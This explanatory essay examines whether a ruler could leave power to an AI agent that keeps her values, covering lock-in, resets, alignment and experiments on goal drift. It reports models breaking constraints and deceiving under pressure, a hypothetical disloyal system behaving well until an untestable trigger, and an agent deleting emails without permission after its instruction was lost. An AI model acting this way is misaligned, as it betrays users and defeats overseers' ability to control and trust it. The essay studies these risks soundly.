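# Leaving power to an unchanging AI built from a ruler's values

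## The proposal and the questions it raises

Rulers have passed power to children, parties, councils and written constitutions. Advanced AI may also let them leave it to an AI agent that keeps their current values even after they die or change their minds. No ruler has done this yet. Writers on the long-term effects of AI discuss it mainly as one way a single person's values might govern a society for a very long time.

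The *founder* is the person whose values go into an AI system, and she may head a state, a company or some other body. The *successor agent* is the AI system that receives her power. The *snapshot* is the set of values she holds on the day she makes the agent.

A hypothetical founder governs a small country by three commitments: it grows all its own food, honours its old religion, and lets no foreign soldier enter. She is old, and she trusts none of her possible heirs to keep all three. In this example, no rival can take power from her AI agent, so the outcome depends entirely on how the agent uses that power.

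Her commitments differ in kind. An official could measure whether the country feeds itself, but whether it honours its religion is partly a matter of attitude, and the ban on soldiers is a plain rule. It is also not obvious why she holds these commitments. She may want home-grown food because she fears a blockade, and would drop the policy if blockades became impossible, or she may think a people ought to feed itself regardless of the circumstances. Her speeches may not show which is true, and she may never have asked herself.

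### Why a ruler might want this

The obvious motive for leaving power to such an AI is that rulers die. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains that people have had so little control over what comes after them because they die, cannot precisely determine the next generation's values, and cannot set up institutions that will reliably represent their goals. Karnofsky notes in *Weak point in “most important century”* that plenty of emperors and dictators would have liked to keep things as they were. They could hand power to children or allies, but a lot changes with each handover, and many handovers happen over a long enough period.

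*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for Forethought, cites two views on how much succession matters in practice. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The two are compatible, because Sandberg's figure concerns how long a ruler keeps office and Caplan's claim concerns what happens to the ideology once the ruler has gone. A founder who cares more about her values than her tenure should therefore worry about ideological change under her successors.

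The ruler should worry even if her heirs are sincere. *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* (Tomasik, 2020) suggests that the early Christians would probably consider many liberal forms of today's Christianity heretical. Devout successors could each adjust the founder's religion a little, without meaning to betray it, until she would no longer recognise her country. Officials are also a worry, because a regime can never be sure that its supporters will stay loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters.

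A ruler might instead try to live longer. MacAskill thinks that AI-driven progress in medicine could one day extend human life dramatically, but a longer life would also give her values more time to change. Responding to MacAskill's earlier work, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality is far from enough for stable values, since individuals change theirs within an ordinary lifetime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list ageing, hunger, social pressure, and new information or arguments among the causes of such change. Medicine might remove ageing, but a ruler who lived for thousands of years would still meet an enormous number of new arguments.

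There is some evidence on how much people change over a lifetime, but none over thousands of years. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, analysed eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. They estimated how much the average levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, change between adolescence and old age. The traits changed about as much as things like income, self-esteem and life satisfaction, and often more. Yet the 887 Americans the researchers asked rated these traits as changing less than nearly everything else on the list. Personality traits are not values, and we cannot infer from a population average what one ruler would do. It is an extrapolation, though a natural one, to say that a ruler who drifts noticeably in seventy years would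 drift a long way in seven thousand.

A ruler may not expect their own values to change. In the experiments reported in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less in the future than they remembered them changing over the same length of time in the past. Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. So some rulers will worry about how their values might change and others won't, and this difference may have little to do with how much their values would actually change.

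### Stalin's copies

MacAskill illustrates the proposal by imagining that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) Stalin could then have lived on indefinitely and copied himself until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. MacAskill concludes that such a regime could persist indefinitely if no one outside interfered.

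The example treats an upload and a trained imitation alike, though an upload would reproduce the workings of Stalin's brain, while an imitation would reproduce whatever patterns its makers could find in the record he left. It also counts the imitation's survival as Stalin's own. MacAskill can set both issues aside because his subject is whether values could persist at all, but a ruler deciding whether to hand over power can't. If the imitation is merely Stalin-like, a Stalin-like regime would last forever, but Stalin himself would not survive.

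Another question is which of a ruler's values should go into the agent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly self-interested, so copies of one brain could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. An army of copies that each wanted to rule seems unlikely to be stable. The founder with the three commitments presumably wants an agent that shares her aims for the country but not her desire for office, so the agent would not be a copy of her.

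### Lock-in and value drift

*Lock-in* is the usual word for what Stalin's copies would achieve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, but afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes still has a non-trivial probability. *Global value lock-in* applies the idea to values. Powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values before the lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much narrower range, and it is very unlikely that any will ever adopt values from outside it.

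The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. This leaves unclear who would be unable to change them. A successor agent might have the power to let foreign soldiers in, yet be certain never to do so. Defining lock-in by probabilities avoids this problem, and MacAskill favours that definition for much the same reason.

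Lock-in in this sense requires only that the future has become predictable, so the surviving values need not be the ones the founder held. If her agent misunderstood her on the first day and kept acting on that misunderstanding for ten thousand years, that would also be lock-in.

*Value drift* is change in what an agent or institution aims at that its earlier self would not have endorsed. If a blight threatens the wheat in the founder's country and her agent switches the fields to barley, its methods have changed but its aim has not. Suppose the agent then comes to believe that trade protects people from hunger better than farming does, and opens the ports to foreign grain. Whether this is drift depends on whether the founder would have endorsed it on the day of the snapshot, and she might have if she only ever cared about hunger.

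### Three ways to build the agent

The founder could set out her values in a *specification*, a written statement of values that developers either train an AI system to follow or give it as instructions. The AI company Anthropic already trains its Claude models on such a document, which it calls a constitution. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) objects that this constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and he wants public institutions to have that authority instead. But a specification would appeal to a founder because she would be its sole author.

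Or she could let a machine learn her values from her record. A *behavioural model* is an AI system that developers train or prompt on a person's record and answers to predict what the person would say or do. Simple versions are in use. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the financial technology company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). He then opened it to any of his more than 1,000 employees "who wants to have a dialogue with me". The double drafts text and answers questions, but it does not run Circle. A start-up called Sensay plans to model departing employees so that their firms can consult the models after they leave, which is a little closer to succession.

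A behavioural model only makes predictions. To turn it into a ruler, developers would have to add a goal, something like doing whatever the model predicts the founder would choose. In practice they would probably combine methods. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an AI system that spends a long time questioning the people whose values it is to hold, including about edge cases, and also stores a huge amount of data about them for later predictions.

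The remaining route is *brain emulation*, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as its owner did. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect newly designed AGI to arrive before brain emulation. Emulation is included here only as a contrast, because a much fuller copy of the founder helps show what a text or a predictive model leaves out. An emulation would not be unchanging by nature either, since it would be subject to much of the same drift as a human.

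### What "unchanging" could mean

The most literal kind of unchanging agent is frozen software, whose code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) stay the same. Keeping software intact is the easy part, for reasons covered in the technical case for stability. But identical software can behave in new ways when given new inputs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that error correction keeps the stored data right but doesn't prevent unpredictable changes that arise when the system processes data correctly. A frozen agent would also know only what it knew at the start, plus whatever someone told it afresh each time.

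A more practical design would fix the goals and let the agent keep learning about everything else. The founder's agent could study new crops for centuries and still aim for the country to feed itself. This works if the goals are stored separately from everything that learning changes. Human values seem more like a collection of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if an AI system's values were similar, learning might shift them. Hanson doubts that AGI would keep its goals separate in this way.

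Another option is a regular *reset*, which restarts an AI system from a stored earlier copy and removes whatever it has learned since. Karnofsky describes an extreme form, in which a whole virtual society of digital people resets if any key thing in it changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose a version that is more useful for a successor agent, which involves restarting the original agent when a new or grave question comes up, telling it what it needs to know, and asking for its judgment. They concede that constantly resetting every system would make it impossible to act competently in the world. They also recognise that the fresh copy's judgment might depend on how someone summarised the situation for it. After three hundred years the summary would be long, and whoever wrote it would have a good deal of power.

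### Three questions

One question is *fidelity*, or how closely the agent's judgments would match those the founder would have made. On one view, a sufficiently advanced AI could store even very subtle values and keep them for as long as it runs. Critics expect a *caricature* that exaggerates a few of her traits, makes her views too consistent and fills the gaps with a stereotype. Others hold that a faithful agent would have to be able to change its mind, because she could. Any measure of fidelity has to allow for people's own inconsistency, so researchers judge models of people against *test–retest agreement*, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again later.

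What should the agent do in cases the founder never considered? Suppose an ally offers to station autonomous weapons on her soil, with no soldiers nearby. An agent that follows the letter of her ban would accept, while one that follows its purpose would probably refuse. The agent could also ask what she would have said on the day of the snapshot, or follow her *extrapolated values*, meaning what she would value after learning more and thinking longer, which might not include the ban. A sufficiently cautious agent could try to prevent new cases by halting technological change.

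Would the founder be ruling? Some would say she rules through the agent, as monarchs have ruled through officials. Others would say power has passed to the agent, or to the people who maintain and brief it. Theories of authority and of personal identity bear on who is right. If the agent does wrong, someone should presumably answer for it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for AI agents that outlive the people they act for, raises the problem of who that could be once the author of a will can no longer consent or repent. These questions can arise even while the founder is alive. If she changed her mind about foreign soldiers and ordered the agent to let them in, an agent working as she designed it would refuse.

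## The case that the agent would preserve the founder's values

To keep refusing foreign soldiers three hundred years after the founder's death, the agent would need a record of her values detailed enough to apply to new cases. That record would have to survive, and the agent would have to keep acting on it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest argument that AGI could meet these conditions. They write about institutions made up of many AI systems. A successor agent would probably be such an institution, with copies commanding the army, running the ministries and judging disputes.

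They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they briefly discuss the separate question of how likely anyone is to build one. They think there is a solid case that information could be preserved and that a dominant institution could fend off threats. They are less certain that developers could give AI systems the intended values and keep those values in place. They know of no credible objection to total stability on that point, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

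### A record richer than writing

The biblical writers have influenced today's world far more than people who lived before writing. But someone who wanted to follow their views on embryo screening, for example, could not work out what they would have thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attribute this to the low bandwidth of writing, since the biblical writers did not record their views in enough detail to settle the dilemmas that new technologies raise.

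A written constitution for the founder's country would have the same gap. An official applying the rule "No foreign soldier may enter" would still have to decide whether an ally's army engineers may come unarmed after an earthquake, or whether a citizen who once served in another country's army counts as a foreign soldier. The founder could add clauses for both cases, but she couldn't think of every case in her lifetime.

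The proposed long questioning of the founder could close much of this gap. The AI might ask about the engineers, then about engineers with sidearms, then about engineers who stay for a year under their own general. It might eventually learn whether she objects to the weapons, the foreign command or the appearance of dependence. A statute book could record the same answers, but a judge would still have to guess what connected them, while the AI would also learn what she wanted the rule for. To predict her views on matters nobody had raised, the AI would have to model her judgments accurately. Researchers can test whether AI models do this for living people.

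### Keeping the record intact

Engineers protect digital data with error correction. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them share. Suppose each of three copies of a stored bit (a 0 or a 1) has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies have flipped, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%. Real hardware is far more reliable than this, and more efficient codes can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes with a modest amount of extra storage.

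The same trick protects a running program. Engineers can split the computation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common result. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that to hold the error rate constant, the amount of hardware only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of operations.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. That is reasonable for small hardware faults, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. The proposed solution is to scatter copies across the Earth and replace any that are lost. Large accidents are easy to notice, so the keepers would know when to act, and only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy every copy. This would be harder for the founder of a small country, because one flood or earthquake might reach everything inside her borders. She would probably want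 vaults abroad, even though foreigners she distrusts would control them.

Still, this is the strongest part of the case, because there is no good reason to think a well-funded state would lose a file it was determined to keep.

### Whether the agent would have her values to begin with

Preserving the agent's file perfectly would not preserve the founder's values if the agent had the wrong goals to begin with. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend is called the *alignment problem*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had solved it, but they assume that people could with enough time and effort.

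They argue that a founder needs to solve only a fairly easy version of the problem, because an AI of roughly human ability would be enough to govern. Her agent would not have to keep up with less careful competitors, since a dominant institution could ban them. The institution could therefore use methods too slow for a commercial developer, such as spending years studying the inner workings of one system. They also think an AI could be more reliable than a human official, who always has some private wish for status or survival. Developers could test it in thousands of simulated crises before it held any power.

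By their standard, an aligned system must pursue the goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated human would, and any failures must be honest mistakes. An agent could occasionally misjudge a harvest and still count as aligned, but not if it looked for ways to weaken the regime.

As of late 2026 the problem remains unsolved. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites tests in which many leading models, under pressure, broke constraints or engaged in multi-step deception, and newer generations were not reliably safer. Evaluators also lack an agreed criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift. The feasibility claim still stands, because it is about what people could achieve with enough effort, but handing over power before the problem is solved would be riskier. The three authors expect that if alignment fails,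 misaligned AI systems would be more likely than human heirs to end up in charge.

### One imperfect handover against many

The founder might not need an agent that shares all her values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people could reasonably prefer a single handover to an AI that mostly shares their values over a long series of handovers between human generations, with a little of those values lost each time.

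As an invented example, suppose each human heir keeps 95% of the previous ruler's values, while the agent captures only 80% of the founder's values but never changes. The fourth heir still has about 81% of the founder's values, but the fifth has only about 77% (0.95⁵), and from then on the agent is ahead. If each heir rules for twenty years, the fifth comes to power 80 years after the founder's death. The last column of the table shows the result if the agent drifts too, losing 4% of what it has left during each heir's reign.

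| Handover to heir number | Heirs | Agent that never drifts | Agent that loses 4% per reign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 81% | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 68% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% | 55% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% | 37% |

With that much drift, the agent doesn't preserve the founder's values better than the heirs do until the eighteenth handover, some 340 years after the founder's death. So the comparison depends heavily on whether the agent's values stay fixed.

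It also makes the doubtful assumptions that values come in equal units and that nobody ever recovers a lost one. An heir can revive a neglected religion by going back to its texts, but the agent can never recover what it missed on the first day. The missing fifth could also include the thing the founder cared about most. She might well prefer heirs who slowly forget all three of her commitments over an agent that keeps two forever but never understood the third.

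### Resets and supervision

Learning might change the agent's values in different ways, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman single out one as especially hard to handle. Most goals are defined in terms of other concepts, whose meanings can shift. After a century of autonomous weapons, the agent's idea of a soldier might be quite different from the founder's, and the ban would then cover different things even though nobody had edited it.

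Their main remedy is the reset, in which a fresh copy of the original agent judges each hard case. To make it harder for whoever briefs the judge to steer the result, they suggest briefing many copies, each with a different summary and with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and then all could discuss the case. They think this would remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all.

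These judges would not do most of the work of government, since designing coastal defences, for example, takes years of accumulated knowledge. The proposal would let a system doing such work learn, but less-experienced copies of it would have to approve each of its designs. These copies might not know whether a sea wall was the best one available, but they should notice a harbour built to land foreign troops.

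Supervisors could also test the engineer in simulated emergencies. However, the authors note that a disloyal system could behave well until it saw an input that testers can't practically produce, such as the factors of a sufficiently large number, which are easy to check but very hard to find. They propose supervising systems whenever something recognisably unprecedented happens, and using tools that show what is going on inside them. With good enough tools, a supervisor might detect a change of goals without reading the argument that caused it, which matters because the same argument might persuade the supervisor.

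One proposal for complicated values is to have a central interpreter, rather than thousands of officials who each hold their own version. The officials would then only need to share the interpreter's goals and ask it when they were unsure. The interpreter could also put a great deal of effort into each ruling. Because one corrupted interpreter could mislead the entire state, the proposal calls for several, with any disagreements settled before a ruling took effect.

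MacAskill describes a simpler version of the scheme. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution, which could be very complex, and gives it the goal of enforcing that constitution. The AGI either runs the country itself or settles disputes for police and military machines that obey the constitution. Its keepers store copies of its weights in several places and reload the original to check that later versions, which have kept learning, still have the original goals. MacAskill notes that a single country could do this within its own borders, which is all the founder wants.

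He compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. The comparison is a little generous, because Madison's ghost would know what Madison meant, while the reloaded AGI would know only how it originally read the text. Every later check would therefore confirm any mistake in that reading.

### The limits of taking a vote

For drift that is effectively random, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds each judge a case independently, and that the institution follow the majority. Copies of one AI system have the same training and presumably the same blind spots, so their errors, unlike failures in stored bits, are mostly related. If three such judges each err 1% of the time, their majority would be wrong more often than the 0.03% that the earlier calculation gives.

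*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, states that when voters' errors are correlated, a majority vote can be wrong more often than the average voter, though never more than twice as often. If three judges each err 1% of the time, the majority errs 1.5% of the time in the worst case, where exactly two judges err together whenever any judge errs.

Existing AI models make the same mistakes as one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models assessed about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. According to *Odds Law* (2026), *n* votes with a correlation of γ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent ones. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so by this formula even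 a million judges like them would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

A majority vote among models is sometimes less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are more strongly correlated.

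The form of the question matters too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong, but it did find some open-ended mathematics and coding problems that they all got wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can produce a correct answer to those problems. A ruling on a new kind of weapon is closer to an open-ended problem.

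If a single copy of the agent errs 1% of the time, and nine in ten of those errors come from cases that mislead every copy, a majority of three would still err about 0.9% of the time. Voting protects the founder from a copy that has gone wrong by accident, and the three authors claim only that. It does not correct a misunderstanding that every copy has had since she made the agent.

### Hanson's objection

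Hanson says that people's values change within a lifetime, and that the values of other long-lived things often change too. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software never dies, but he observes that its values often change too, and that it "consistently rots". AGI might be an exception if it kept its values in a separate module, but he doubts that it would.

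Some of these examples are more relevant than others. A firm changes partly because new staff arrive with their own aims, and the founder's agent would have no such staff. A person, unlike a program, cannot return to an earlier self. Software is the closest comparison. A stored program changes only when programmers change it, but if they leave it alone, it eventually stops working because the machines and programs around it change. Similarly, if the agent's keepers never update it, it will understand the country a little less each decade, and if they do update it, they may change what it values.

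An AGI's values would be easy to preserve if they were stored in a separate module. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose resets for the case in which the values are mixed in with the rest of the AGI's thinking. A reset restores the entire system, so nobody has to know which part of it contains the values.

This is a good reply to Hanson's doubt about modules but a weaker one to his point about rot. The restored copy knows nothing of the last three hundred years, and what it learns to judge a case might shift its values while it is judging. But its exposure lasts days or weeks instead of centuries, and the next copy starts without the changes. The risk stays small as long as nothing carries over between cases. In practice, some influence would carry over because each new copy would have to read about what earlier copies had done.

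### Experiments on goal drift

Experiments on language-model agents, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps, give some evidence about whether an AI would preserve the founder's values. *Goal drift* is the usual name for these agents' tendency to stray from the goal someone gave them.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had standing instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the opposite goal without ordering a change. The researchers repeated each test 20 times with different random seeds. They scored drift from 0 to 1 as the drop in the share of money going to stocks that matched the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60%,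 for example, scores 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, models told to maximise profit ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a few sentences to say that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other one reduced drift sharply.

In a harder test, the models were told to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end, and then to return to cutting emissions. The longer they pursued profit, the worse most of them did at returning. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Across 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted, even after it had pursued profit for more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), though it was sometimes slow to sell the stocks it already held.

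To find out why the drift happened, the researchers replaced the detour with meaningless text of the same length. There was little drift, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the cause. Drift increased when they filled the history with nonsense replies under the model's name. This suggests that models imitate the behaviour in their record, although most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

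Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation on newer models, with more explicit instructions. The models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then had them continue from the record of GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. Others recognised the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Across the trading tests, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Models recovered better in a simpler simulation of a hospital emergency room, so the effect depends on the setting.

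A freshly reset copy of the founder's agent would be in a similar position. Its values would be unchanged, but it would be reading a record of what earlier versions had done. If they had admitted a few foreign military advisers, and later a few more, the new copy might treat this as settled policy. All the models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may resist better. Even so, the founder would be wise to have her judges rule on a case from her own specification before they see the precedents.

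Drift also depends on whether an instruction agrees with values the model already has from training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with a standing instruction to favour one value over another and code comments arguing for the opposite. When told to put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. When told to favour security, it kept obeying despite comments arguing for efficiency. The other two agents rarely drifted on that pair of values, though one of them, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from an instruction to protect privacy.

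This would be a problem for a founder who took a commercial model and only told it her values. Suppose its developer had trained it to relieve suffering, and in a famine the only available food came with foreign troops to guard it. Every report from the hungry provinces would give the model an argument against her ban on foreign troops, of a kind it was already inclined to accept. She would do better to train her values into the agent. These experiments leave open whether trained-in goals are steadier over long periods, since the goals they tested all came from instructions.

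Agents can also lose an instruction because the software running them deletes it. A model can only take in so much text at once, so on long jobs the software replaces the history with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before the software summarised its history. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the instruction was repeated after the summary, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 sessions. In a wider test, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Storing the instructions separately raised the share kept to over 90%.

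The founder's ban on soldiers is an instruction of this kind. An agent could keep the country safe, fed and devout while working from a summary that left out the ban, and it would have no reason to suspect the omission. Keeping a separate, permanent copy of her specification would be an easy precaution.

A personality can shift while the goals stay the same. For *ContextEcho* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 long working sessions with coding agents. They gave 23 models the history of one session, cut off at various points, and asked questions such as which programming language the model preferred. In 17 models, the usual assistant reserve was weaker than in the same model after meaningless text, by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change came early and did not build up steadily. Summaries didn't undo it, but a short reminder did. The measured size of the effect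 depends a good deal on which AI model does the scoring, and across the full set of sessions the scores differed even on its direction. A later extension to newer models found a large shift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6, so we can't assume that newer models are steadier.

Averages can also hide rare collapses. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. Resets work well against this kind of failure, provided a supervisor notices it before the agent does something irreversible.

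The founder's large archive of personal data could also distort the agent's choices. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored memories of a user's personality traits, such as frugality or impatience, and then set them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. These memories degraded the models' choices at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. An agent that knew the founder was thrifty at home might therefore buy the cheapest drugs for her hospitals, which she would never have done.

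Training her values into the weights would protect them from a careless summary, but only while the weights stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that all the models that retrained on data they had generated became less safe, and that their safety declined further as retraining continued. This is the nearest available evidence on an agent that keeps rewriting itself, though safety training is not the same as a founder's values. It supports MacAskill's arrangement, in which the stored original examines each new version. The founder would want that examination to happen before the new version had any power.

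## The case that the agent would be a frozen caricature

Resets and stored originals keep an agent close to its first version, which doesn't help the founder if that version misunderstood her. Sceptics expect that it would, because they think the evidence about any person's values is ambiguous. They also argue that a powerful agent that never changes could do more damage with a small misunderstanding than a human heir could. Much of the work behind this case is about AI systems in general, so applying it to a ruler takes further argument.

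### Many values fit the same conduct

Suppose the founder turned away foreign soldiers eleven times in forty years, and developers train her agent on those decisions. She may have refused because she feared conquest, or because she thought a proud people should guard itself whatever the danger. She may even have believed, wrongly, that foreign troops betrayed her country in her grandfather's war. Any of these motives would explain all eleven refusals, but each would produce a different successor:

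| New situation | Fear of conquest | Pride | Belief in the betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defences make conquest impossible | Admits soldiers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Historians prove the betrayal never happened | Refuses | Refuses | Admits soldiers |
| Only foreign troops can stop an invader | Admits soldiers | Refuses | Refuses |

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer what people want from what they do. Its methods usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without that assumption.

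"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into two parts. The *reward function* scores every action in every situation and represents what she wants. The *planner* turns those scores into conduct and contains all her biases and mistakes. The paper proves that for any conduct and any reward function, some planner would produce that conduct from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same conduct no matter what the person wants. Watching her for longer doesn't help to identify what she wants, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

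Choosing the simplest explanation of the ruler's conduct may not reveal her values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce her conduct, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of that conduct, and some absurd explanations are barely longer than this minimum. One is that she wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another is that she is perfectly rational and her only wish, in each situation, is to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify her biases and how strongly each one affects her. Their result also assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

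A sensible explanation of someone's behavior has an opposite that is about equally simple. Suppose the founder scores keeping soldiers out at +1 and letting them in at −1, and always chooses the higher score. If we reverse both scores and have her always choose the lower one, she still keeps them out, and the program describing her is barely any longer. An agent that relied on simplicity alone could therefore conclude that she had always wanted an occupation and had consistently failed to bring one about.

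Nothing in the founder's record rules out that conclusion. Any sane developer would reject it, but only because of what developers already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*. Developers can't do without them, so whoever chooses them helps decide which values are attributed to the founder.

The developers could not make the agent imitate her without asking why she acted as she did, because they only have a record of her past acts. The absurd explanations all predict the same acts, but to predict what she would do once conquest was impossible, the developers need a view about why she refused before. An imitation would also copy her mistakes along with her values, and might go on blaming the neighbour after historians had cleared it.

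Inferring preferences works in some settings. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey economists' and computer scientists' methods for doing this. The largest real-world application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. It is fairly safe to assume that most travellers choose sensible routes. There are also millions of similar trips to learn from, whereas the founder made only eleven decisions about foreign soldiers, all in different circumstances.

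Her developers would also have less room for error than this success suggests. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild mistakes about how a person's choices relate to her preferences can lead to very large mistakes about those preferences.

### Asking the founder

The best reply is that the founder is alive and wants her agent to understand her. The long questioning that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose in their Forethought report could include whether she would admit the neighbour's soldiers if an archive cleared the neighbour of the betrayal. A firm no would rule out one column of the table. Her developers could work out in advance what to ask about, since Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much ambiguity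 the field's most common models leave.

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". They hope a few minimal assumptions, combined with sufficient data, will be enough. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. An AI system that has learned from human writing has presumably picked up many of them. Believing most of what a willing founder says about herself requires only one more modest assumption.

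But her answers may not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people's statements about their own values varied with the order of the questions. In another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the opposite answer. The founder might welcome foreign army engineers if the interviewer first describes earthquake victims under the rubble, but not if the interviewer starts with the history of occupations. Asking in both orders, on many days, would show which of her answers were firm. For the rest, the agent could record that she was undecided. It would become a caricature if it picked one answer and treated her as certain.

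Saddam Hussein's case shows how a plausible reading of a ruler can survive long questioning. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (National Security Archive, 2009) reports that agents held 20 formal interviews and at least five casual conversations with him in 2004, after his capture. They wanted to know, among other things, why he had obstructed weapons inspectors when he had no banned weapons left. In *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (2023), the historian Samuel Helfont recounts that after weeks of questioning, Saddam let slip that he feared an Iranian invasion. The lead interviewer, George Piro, concluded that Saddam had tried to deter Iran by leaving the world unsure whether he had banned weapons.

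Scholars have since found no evidence of that strategy in millions of pages of internal Iraqi records. One points out that the inspectors' demands would have exposed the agency that protected Saddam from coups, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Another argues that Saddam's admissions only brought harsher demands, so he stopped cooperating.

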